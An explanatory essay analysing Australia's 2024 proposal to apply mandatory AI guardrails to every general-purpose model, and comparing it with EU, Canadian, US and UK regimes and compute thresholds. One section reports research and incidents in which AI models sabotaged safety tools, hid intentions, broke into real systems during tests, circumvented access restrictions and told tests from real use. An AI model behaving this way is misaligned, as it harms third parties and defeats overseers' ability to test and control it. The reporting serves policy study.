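# Ed Husic's proposal to apply AI guardrails to all general-purpose AI models

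## What the 2024 paper proposed for general-purpose models

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legal duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence. Much of the proposal concerned sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but it also covered every general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that can be used for many purposes, like the model behind ChatGPT. Ed Husic, a minister in the industry and science portfolio from June 2022 to May 2025, announced the proposal in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (2026), reported that in November 2026, after Husic had left the portfolio, the government announced duties for developers of frontier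 models, the most capable models of their time.

The proposal grew out of a public consultation in 2023, which drew more than 500 submissions. The department heard calls for guardrails on legitimate but high-risk uses of AI, and also on unforeseen risks from powerful frontier models. Husic released the government's interim response in January 2024. In the department's *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, he promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings while leaving the great majority of low-risk AI largely unaffected. He named a temporary group of twelve experts in the department's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). The group first met on 2 February, and its term ran to 30 June. The department published the proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), on 5 September. The public had until 4 October to respond, and the department's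 *Published responses* records more than 300 submissions.

### Two ways to count as high-risk

An AI system could be high-risk because of what people use it for, or because of the kind of model it is.

For AI with known or foreseeable uses, the department proposed six principles for judging whether it is high-risk, rather than a fixed list. Under the first five, an organisation would consider the risk of harm to a person's human rights; to a person's physical or mental health or safety; to a person's legal position, including through defamation; to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups; and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. Under the sixth, it would weigh the severity and extent of those harms: how many people they would affect, how badly, how probably, and how well existing measures already contain them. The same technology can be high-risk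 in some uses and not in others. Facial recognition, for example, need not be high-risk when it unlocks its owner's phone, but it may well be when it helps decide who receives a government service.

This method depends on assessing a particular use, but a general-purpose model has no settled use. The department therefore added a category for such models, reasoning that it may be too late to prevent a particular harm by the time anyone can foresee it. It defined a GPAI model as any model "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" in a variety of ways, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems.

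The wording was adapted from an amendment to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the Canadian government was then trying to pass as part of Bill C-27. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), had sent the amendment to a parliamentary committee with several others in November 2023. It defined a "general-purpose system" as one "designed for use, or that is designed to be adapted for use" across many fields and activities, including some that nobody had contemplated during development. The text appears in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023).

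Australia's definition covers models instead of systems and replaces "designed" with "capable". The second change matters more. A developer can state what it designed a model for, and a regulator can check that statement against the developer's documents, but a model's capabilities don't depend on what the developer intended. For example, a language model sold only for drafting emails can usually also translate, summarise and write a little code. The department wanted this result, and wrote that its definition "focuses on what the technology can do rather than its intended use".

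The definition sets no minimum size, computing power, test score or number of users. It excludes only narrow AI, which the department defined as AI that focuses on defined tasks and can't be used for a broader range of problems without being redesigned. Whether a model is covered therefore depends on the difference between adapting and redesigning it, which the department did not specify. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is a cheap and common way to make a model do new tasks. If it counts as adaptation, most language models, whatever their size, are GPAI models.

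After the definition comes the operative sentence: "the Australian Government proposes to apply mandatory guardrails to all GPAI models".

### How settled the scope was

Eleven pages earlier, the department had said the same category "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models". In a statute, the two descriptions would cover very different sets of models. A small language model that runs on a phone meets the definition of GPAI, but few people in 2024 would have called it advanced. The department may have treated the two descriptions as equivalent. The paper's examples of GPAI were OpenAI's GPT series, DALL-E image generator and Sora video generator, and it called GPAI models "the next evolution of AI". With those products in mind, "all GPAI models" and "highly-capable GPAI models" mean much the same thing.

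Other passages are inconsistent about whether the guardrails would cover all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The department wrote that Australia was "considering whether to specially define and capture GPAI models", which is weaker than proposing to cover them all. It described the guardrails as duties for "high-risk GPAI systems", and a few pages later as duties for GPAI models, without the qualifier "high-risk".

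Question 6 of the consultation reopened the issue of scope: "Should mandatory guardrails apply to all GPAI models?" Question 7 was about which indicators might mark a GPAI model as high-risk. The department suggested the six principles, a measure of technical capability, or advice from government or a scientific panel. In Question 11, it invited ideas for adapting the guardrails to different GPAI models, "for example low-risk and high-risk GPAI models". That distinction makes sense only if the government was ready to give up the definition under which every GPAI model is high-risk. The department also said that it would consider a subset of the guardrails, or different guardrails, for GPAI models.

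The capability measure in question 7 was a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The department gave 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS" as examples, and its glossary defined FLOPS as floating-point operations per second. That unit measures a computer's speed, whereas a training threshold counts total operations. The error is small and easy to fix, but it suggests that the department had not yet worked out the details of the alternative to covering every model.

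Law firms advising clients read the proposal differently. Baker McKenzie's *Australia* (2024) states that the guardrails "will apply to all GPAI models". In MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI*, Read, Evans and colleagues (2024) treated the scope as open, telling clients that the government wanted views on whether to cover every GPAI model or a subset chosen by risk indicators. Sparke Helmore took general-purpose AI as a whole to be the second high-risk category, with ChatGPT and DALL-E as examples. The consultation paper contains passages that support each reading. Read and colleagues described the proposal's status more accurately, since a consultation paper does not impose rules. Baker McKenzie correctly identified the government's initial preference for covering all models, but the government had publicly invited arguments against it.

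### The guardrails and what GPAI developers would owe

The ten guardrails, in short form, would require organisations to:

1. establish and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a strategy for compliance;
2. run a process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect AI systems and manage the quality and provenance of data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them after release;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
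6. tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use or outcomes of AI;
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the organisation has met the guardrails, and certify the result.

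On the same day, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for all organisations. Baker McKenzie noted that its first nine guardrails are identical in form to the proposed mandatory ones, while its tenth concerns engagement with stakeholders. Apart from legal force, the mandatory list therefore added only conformity assessment.

The department divided responsibility for the guardrails between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. Each task would go to whoever had the information and control to do it. For example, only the developer of a large model knows what data went into it, so deployers could not reasonably answer for that data. Guardrail 7 would apply only to deployers. Most of the others would apply to both groups, and several were especially important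 for GPAI developers.

Under guardrail 2, a GPAI developer would be responsible for risks across all foreseeable uses of the model by its clients, while each client would assess only its own use. The developer would also manage flaws in the model itself, such as biases and security vulnerabilities. This is a broad duty for a company with thousands of clients. It also covers only risks the developer can foresee, which is odd for a category that exists because of unforeseeable ones. However, the department suggested that risk management might include monitoring for unintended consequences as they arose.

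Guardrail 4 does more to address unforeseen risks. Before release, GPAI developers would have to conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous or unexpected abilities. They would also have to evaluate the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), training data and architecture. After release, they would keep monitoring and refining their systems, using information from deployers. The department did not list which capabilities would count as dangerous or set a test result that would bar a release. It came closest under guardrail 2, where it said an organisation might find risks so severe that it should reconsider a deployment.

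The data duties in guardrail 3 would apply to every developer of high-risk AI, but they would most affect those who train models on text and images from across the internet. Developers would have to obtain data legally, disclose its sources, track its provenance and keep out child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. The department left the overlap with copyright law to separate work led by the Attorney-General's Department.

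Guardrail 6 would require developers to build in ways for deployers to label a model's output as AI-generated, where technically feasible, such as watermarking, which embeds a marker that software can later detect. The department acknowledged that even the best techniques had drawbacks, so it proposed a best-efforts standard. Guardrail 8 would require developers to give downstream businesses a summary of a model's capabilities, risks and limitations, with some protection for trade secrets. Those businesses would report serious failures back to the developers.

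Guardrail 9 would require technical documentation of data, design decisions, training and testing, which authorities could demand to see. Organisations that train "large state-of-the-art GPAI models", in which dangerous abilities might emerge, would also have to tell the Australian government about those training runs. This is the only duty that the department reserved for the most advanced models, and it gave no threshold for "large" and no deadline for the disclosure. The clause matters for the argument over scope because it treats frontier models separately from other general-purpose models.

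Under guardrail 10, the developer would need a conformity assessment before release. The developer, an outside body or a government regulator could carry it out. The developer would need another one periodically, and after any retraining or change that significantly affected compliance. The department wrote this guardrail with finished systems in mind and did not explain how an assessor would certify a model whose eventual uses were still unknown.

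### Three cases

Applying the definitions to three hypothetical but ordinary products shows where the uncertainty lay. The first is a frontier model that a foreign laboratory offers online. The second is a small open-weight model that an Australian start-up fine-tunes to summarise documents. Open-weight means that anyone can download and alter the model's trained parameters. The third is a narrow program that scores job applicants' CVs.

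| Product | High-risk by its uses? | High-risk as a GPAI model? | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Depends on each use | Yes, on either wording | The laboratory | The laboratory, for its own app; any business that builds a service on the model |
| Document summariser | Probably not | Yes if "all" models count; no if only "advanced, highly-capable" ones do | The publisher of the original model and, probably, the start-up | The start-up, and clients who use the tool in their own services |
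| CV screener | Yes | No | The software company | The employer or recruiter |

A frontier model's developer would have to meet every developer obligation on the list, probably including disclosure of its training runs. Its customers' obligations are less clear. The department counted internal use as deployment, so a law firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot would be a deployer. Read literally, the proposal would treat that firm as deploying a high-risk model and require it to keep records and set up a complaints process. The government is very unlikely to have intended this, because it had promised to leave low-risk uses largely alone. It asked for examples of low-risk applications that the rules might catch by mistake and said it would take them into account when considering exemptions or carve-outs like those in the EU, but it drafted neither.

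The summariser raises nearly every open point in the proposal. The original model meets the definition of a GPAI model, since the start-up was able to adapt it. Fine-tuning it for summaries does not remove its other abilities, so the new version is probably a GPAI model too if the test is capability. The start-up could argue that it now sells a narrow system focused on one defined task, and the definitions do not settle the question. The six principles would be unlikely to cover the product if it summarised meeting notes, but they could if it summarised medical records or court evidence.

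The start-up's role is also uncertain. The definition of a developer includes anyone who "adapts" a model, which covers fine-tuning. If the start-up is a developer, it would have to test for dangerous capabilities, describe data it never saw and obtain a conformity assessment, even though its tool only shortens documents. The department recognised this difficulty and asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before becoming a developer, what obligations should apply to open-source models, and how to stop companies from calling a model open just to avoid the rules. It also suggested lighter record-keeping for small businesses. Even if the start-up counted only as a deployer, it might need a new conformity assessment after retraining the model.

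The CV screener performs one task, so it is not a GPAI model. The department gave automated CV scanning as an example of a high-risk use because it affects a person's access to work and may discriminate against certain groups. The company that builds the screener is the developer, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The employer would have to tell applicants about the screener and give them a way to complain. If the company rebuilt the product on a frontier model, the screener would still be high-risk because of its use. The underlying model would also be high-risk, and the laboratory would be responsible for it.

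On a strict reading, the proposal puts the summariser in the same class as the CV screener because of what other people could do with the summariser's model. It leaves out a narrow program that fills in payroll forms from attendance data, which the department gives as an example of a use unlikely to be high-risk.

The companies' obligations in practice would depend on which legal approach the government chose, and it had not yet decided. The department set out three options: writing the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, passing framework legislation that other laws would adopt, or passing a new AI Act with its own regulator. Only a new AI Act would clearly cover upstream developers, because the other two options would depend on the scope and powers of existing laws, many of which place duties on the businesses that use AI.

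## Why the paper covered every general-purpose model

To apply guardrails to the developers of general-purpose models, the government needed a reason to regulate a model before anyone had used it in a risky way. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave one in its proposals paper, but spread the argument over about twenty pages. The argument is set out in order below.

1. Regulating AI by its use works only where people can foresee the use. The department limited its six principles to cases in which the uses are "known or foreseeable".
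2. People put general-purpose models to uses that their makers did not plan. The department wrote that AI models "can perform tasks beyond those intended by their developers", and that this is clearest with GPAI.
3. New abilities can appear as developers train larger models with more data and computing power. The department called these "emergent effects" and said they make it difficult to predict which unintended capabilities will appear, and when.
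4. Harm can spread widely and fast. The department gave this as its reason for considering a special category for GPAI models.
5. By the time anyone can foresee a particular harm, it may be too late to prevent it.
6. The law should therefore attach duties to the model itself, before release.

In an unplanned use, someone applies an ability the developer knows about in an unexpected setting, as when a landlord uses a customer-service chatbot to screen tenants. An emergent ability is one the developer did not know the model had. Any versatile model can be put to unplanned uses, even one small enough to run on a phone, but the department itself says that emergent abilities come with scale.

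### What the department drew on

Regulators of medicines, chemicals and food have long used the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to delay protection when a product might do serious harm. In practice, it often shifts the burden of proof to companies, which must show that a product is acceptably safe before selling it. The department cited Australia's therapeutic goods regime as an existing law that applies before products are sold. It preferred this approach to waiting for long and costly lawsuits to change how companies behave.

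General-purpose models are more like chemicals than medicines. Manufacturers test a drug and seek approval to sell it for a stated condition, but a general-purpose model has no stated use, which is the problem the department was trying to solve. A regulator can assess whether a chemical is toxic without knowing every product that will contain it. Chemicals law also suggests how a law can have a broad scope without imposing every duty on everything it covers. In the European Union, companies must supply more safety data as the tonnage they make or import rises.

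The department cited the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, as scientific support. It quoted the report's warning that governments find it very difficult to close gaps in the law afterwards, because a fix may be out of date by the time it takes effect. That warning concerns slow lawmaking, and would hold even if developers could predict everything their models did. The risks that the department took from the report, such as biased outputs, disinformation and scams, were already familiar in 2024. The department gave no source for its own passage on emergent abilities, which much of its argument depends on.

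The paper's argument about who should carry the duties was stronger. A business that uses a model over the internet cannot alter it, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The business may also lack the information or resources to assess how the developer trained it. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments from Australian researchers, Michael Noetel similarly argued that regulation should target those best able to manage the risks. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland whose research the department cited, thought these were usually the developers of frontier models. Control over training is a good reason to put duties on developers instead of their customers, but it does not show that every developer needs them.

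Open-weight models add a reason to act early. A developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them, so its last chance to remove a dangerous ability is before release. This applies to small models as well as large ones.

### Husic's own reasons

Husic made a more political case. He never mentioned general-purpose models as a class when he launched the proposal, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' transcript, *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*. He came closest when he said that generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, was "more likely to be high risk". Otherwise he explained risk through uses of AI, such as hiring or anything that affects children. He did the same in an interview that Jervis-Bardy reported in *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on ‘risky’ artificial intelligence*, calling a healthcare company that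 used AI to speed up drug development "great" and a firm that used it to hire and fire people "an issue".

At the press conference, a journalist asked Husic whether labels on AI-generated content should be mandatory everywhere. He thought that would be tricky, because businesses in low-risk areas would ask why they had to label everything. His answer seems to conflict with the proposal, because if the guardrails applied to all GPAI models, the labelling duty would cover a chatbot's output in low-risk areas too.

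Much of Husic's case rested on public trust. Australians knew that AI had huge benefits, he said, but wanted protection "if things go off the rails". He cited research by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which less than half of the public believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. He also wanted a person to be able to take over from a system that went wrong. He used Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, to show what happens when people cannot appeal against a decision.

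Husic recalled promising to work with other countries where possible and to "regulate locally where we had to". When a journalist asked whether the guardrails would bind overseas companies, he talked about the consultation and the voluntary standard instead. His answer left unclear whether the guardrails would bind the developers of most highly capable GPAI models, which the department acknowledged came from abroad.

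He made similar points elsewhere. In a Department of Industry, Science and Resources transcript from January 2024, he described mandatory guardrails as "red lines that you cannot cross". The department's release that month said the government was targeting settings "where harms could be difficult to reverse", the closest he came to the argument about acting too late. In June 2025, after losing the portfolio, he told a conference that governments were mostly paralysed, uncertain or unable to agree on a global way forward. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that he called existing regulation a "Swiss cheese landscape" and wanted an Australian AI Act. According to the technology news site InnovationAus, he wanted the Act to give the public confidence.

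These reasons support having a law but don't settle how broad it should be. A law limited to frontier models could also make up for stalled international talks, and one limited to uses such as hiring could also earn public trust. The argument for covering every general-purpose model came from the department.

### Does the argument reach every model?

The department's full argument holds only for models that are very large or very widely used, but its conclusion covers every general-purpose model. An unplanned use is dangerous only if the model can do something dangerous. Someone who gives a small model an unexpected task will often get a poor result, and any harm will usually be of a kind that the six principles already cover. Emergent abilities and rapid spread through the economy are mainly features of the very large or very widely used models.

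Unforeseeable uses alone would also justify regulating far too many technologies. Nobody in 1980 could have listed everything people would do with personal computers, and governments did not require a safety certificate for each one. Some AI models are different because their unforeseen uses could do much more harm. The department named weaponisation as a possible route to catastrophic harm, and that risk depends on which capabilities a model has rather than how many.

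The department had some evidence that large-scale harm does not require the most advanced technology. It reported that people uploaded almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos to the 40 most-used sites in the first three quarters of 2023, more than in all previous years combined. But people make many such videos with dedicated face-swapping programs, which are narrow AI rather than general-purpose models. The harm was also easy to foresee by September 2024. The figures are therefore a weak reason to regulate every general-purpose model, though they are a good reason to regulate deepfakes.

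A better argument for covering every general-purpose model is that the "most capable" models keep changing. A model that leads the field one year is ordinary a few years later, even though it can still do everything it could before. If the law covered only the most capable models at any given time, a dangerous model could fall outside it because someone had built a better one.

### What developers have failed to foresee

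How well developers can predict their models is partly an empirical question, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the department. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), part of the series that began with the interim report of 2024, drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over its content. It concluded that how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. This conclusion gives the department's passage on emergent abilities the authority it lacked.

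The 2026 report also casts doubt on testing. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's scores on standard tests do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. A summary by the British research institute BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights the finding that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* noted that commercial incentives discourage companies from being open, which makes it even harder for outsiders to assess models.

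IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, on an experimental model it trained in real coding environments. The model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The cheating was expected, because the researchers had deliberately given the model information about ways to cheat, but it was surprising that cheating at code led to sabotage.

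Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered transcripts that this search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

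The testers knew that the models might be able to hack, since they were measuring that ability, but they did not foresee the setting. The models' behaviour was still troubling. When Anthropic altered one transcript to give stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything.

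Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these actions significantly less severe than the security incidents.

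So even a developer with full access to its own models can overlook a break-in for more than half a year. The department had warned of this general type of problem in 2024, when it said that AI agents, then at an early stage, might cause more accidents as people used them more. But all of these cases come from a frontier company, and most involve models acting on live computer systems. They are strong evidence about frontier models but very weak evidence about a small model that summarises documents.

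### Duties that work without foresight

Guardrail 2 covers only "known or foreseeable" risks, so any risks developers cannot foresee have to be caught mainly through adversarial testing before release, and through monitoring and incident reports afterwards.

Adversarial testers can try to make a model write malicious software without having to predict who would misuse it or why. But they will miss abilities they don't think to look for, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some risks also arise only when people start working with a system. Carolyn Semmler, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, told Scimex that these "cannot be predicted by looking at the model performance alone".

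The department relied heavily on deployers to catch problems after a system's release. Its table of responsibilities gives them, and not developers, the job of watching a system "to identify unforeseen risks". Deployers see how people use a product, so they are well placed to notice trouble, but the department wanted to regulate GPAI developers precisely because deployers often can't assess or fix a model's deeper flaws. Deployers would report incidents to the developer, and the department proposed no general duty to report them to the government, so a regulator might learn of an unforeseen harm only by asking for the records. The government did promise mandatory reporting of AI security breaches in November 2026, after an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

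The timing also poses a problem. If it is too late to act once a harm becomes foreseeable, monitoring comes too late and prevention depends on tests before release. If monitoring can catch problems in time, the department overstated the need to act before release. Which is true probably depends on the harm. A developer can correct a biased chatbot after complaints, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that helps people make weapons. For some harms, even a check at release comes too late, since Anthropic's models broke into real systems while the company was still testing them.

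The best defence of the broad category is that a narrow one requires the government to guess in advance which models are dangerous, as a compute threshold does. With a broad category, every developer could run some basic checks, and any further obligations would depend on the results. The department allowed for this, writing that guardrails should be "tailored to the particular risk profile of an AI system" and that measures to reduce a risk must be proportionate to its severity and likelihood. A start-up with a document summariser might then only have to rely on the original developer's test results and check that its fine-tuning had not weakened any safeguards. A laboratory whose model proved good at hacking would need an outside assessment.

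This is a sound defence of a tiered system, but the department had only asked for ideas about tiers, not designed any. As drafted, the proposal could require a conformity assessment from both the start-up and the laboratory. *Mandatory Guardrails*, an account of one submission to the consultation, predicts that a single set of guardrails for all models and developers would probably regulate too much, too little, or both. Both is the most likely result, because certification would be a real expense for the start-up, while a frontier model that could detect that it was being tested might pass and still be dangerous. Unforeseeable risk can justify asking every GPAI developer to look for dangerous abilities, provided that this is inexpensive for small models, but it is a much weaker reason to impose all the other duties on every developer.

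## How the scope compared with rules abroad

Australia proposed applying all ten guardrails to every general-purpose model. The European Union has two tiers for these models, with light duties for most and heavier ones for the most capable. When the consultation opened, Information Age described Australia's plan as "European Union-style", which was fair for the rules on high-risk uses but not for those on general-purpose models. The nearest equivalent to Australia's single tier was in a Canadian bill that never became law.

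### The case for matching other countries

Most highly capable GPAI models come from abroad, so the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reasoned that aligning Australia's rules with those of other jurisdictions would reduce the compliance burden on industry and government. It also expected compatible rules to help Australian exporters, attract foreign investment and prevent a "race to the bottom" in which countries compete by weakening their safeguards. But it wanted the rules to allow for local needs, such as Indigenous control over cultural material and data.

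The argument about costs is sound where Australian duties match those abroad. A developer that has already documented a model for European regulators can send much the same file to Australia, but it saves nothing on a duty that exists only in Australia. Aligning with other countries is therefore a reason to cover every general-purpose model only if those countries cover the same models with similar duties.

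In one passage, the department used alignment with international commitments to support a narrower scope. It wrote that focusing on "the most advanced AI systems" would build on promises developers had already made under the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

### Canada's single tier

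The department adapted its definition of GPAI from Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it read as treating all GPAI as inherently high-risk "because of the nature and ability of such models". Anyone offering a general-purpose system would have had to take measures relating to its data, assess reasonably foreseeable harms, test whether safeguards worked, allow for human oversight and describe the system in plain language.

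These duties resemble several of the Australian guardrails, but the department's examples from Canada did not include a conformity assessment. The Australian proposal included one and also changed "designed" to "capable", so it went further than the broadest foreign proposal it cited.

The Canadian bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. It had been the closest precedent for Australia's proposals paper, published four months earlier.

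### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

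Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the provider can contest this. The European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the tier, using criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

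In Europe, "all general-purpose models" covers fewer models than the phrase suggests. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is indicative, and a model above it that can only transcribe speech would not qualify. The Australian definition set no minimum amount of training compute.

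The guidelines also covered start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to summarise documents takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Australian start-up would not be a provider under European rules. The department had noticed a related rule in the Act, under which a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the developer's duties. It did not propose an equivalent cut-off for Australia.

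The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which providers can use to show that they comply. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for those in the upper tier. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

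### The United States and the United Kingdom

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered far fewer models than Husic's proposal. In practice, the order used computing power as its test, though the department described the test as "thresholds of capability". Until officials set a better test, developers had to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower figure reflected concern that a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. Developers had to give the federal government their training plans, details of how they protected the models' weights, and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

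States have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

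*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. California may still go beyond disclosure. In November 2026, it announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has joined New York and California, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

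In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek legislation for developers of "the most powerful" AI models. The department listed this promise among the foreign developments that supported its own plan, although the promise concerned only a small subset of the models in the Australian plan. The British government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### Where the Australian text sat

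| Regime | General-purpose models covered | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2024 proposal | All | Can be used, or adapted, for a variety of purposes | All ten guardrails, including conformity assessment |
| Canada's draft act (lapsed January 2025) | All | Designed for use, or to be adapted for use, across many fields | Data measures, impact assessment, tests of safeguards, human oversight |
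| EU AI Act, basic tier | All | Generality, with 10^23 operations as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Those with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation | Basic duties plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | The largest | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government |
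| UK plan (no government bill by end of 2025) | The most powerful | None published | None published |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier models of large developers | As in California | Safety framework, incident reports |

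Australia's proposal, like Canada's, would have imposed substantial duties on AI models simply because they were general-purpose. The EU also regulates every general-purpose model, but for most of them it mainly requires paperwork. It requires adversarial testing only for the upper tier, and even those models don't need a conformity assessment. Australia would have required that assessment for every general-purpose model, regardless of size, whereas the EU requires it for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

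This weakens the department's argument about costs. A foreign developer could have reused much of its European work for a frontier model, but for a small model it would have had only documentation to reuse, because European rules require neither adversarial testing nor a certificate for small models. The mismatch was largest for the least dangerous models. A basic tier like Europe's, which the consultation left open as an option, would have removed most of the problem.

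### How a compute threshold works

Apart from the British plan, every regime that singles out the most capable models does so at least partly by training compute. For language models a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from.

The department's two example thresholds would have excluded most or all of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which came out two months before the proposals paper. Meta trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for the smallest, 6 × 10^24 for the middle one and 4 × 10^25 for the largest. A threshold of 10^25 would cover only the largest, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover none. The definition in the proposals paper covers all three.

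Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Small companies also generally fall below such a threshold, so they don't need a special exemption. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 290,000 days to perform 10^25 operations, so a developer would need about 10,000 of them to do it in a month, which few companies can afford.

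Training compute measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter. Under this approach, crossing the threshold would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, and the results would determine which safeguards a developer needs. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Europe's upper tier partly matches this advice, since the European Commission can add models below the 10^25 threshold.

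A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year because developers keep spending more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

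Improving algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put AI systems and tests on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in 15 months. A law that raised its threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable would exempt models just as they became more capable.

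Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator could manage that number, but dangerous models could still fall below the threshold as larger ones appeared.

### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that the 10^26 threshold is already too high. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

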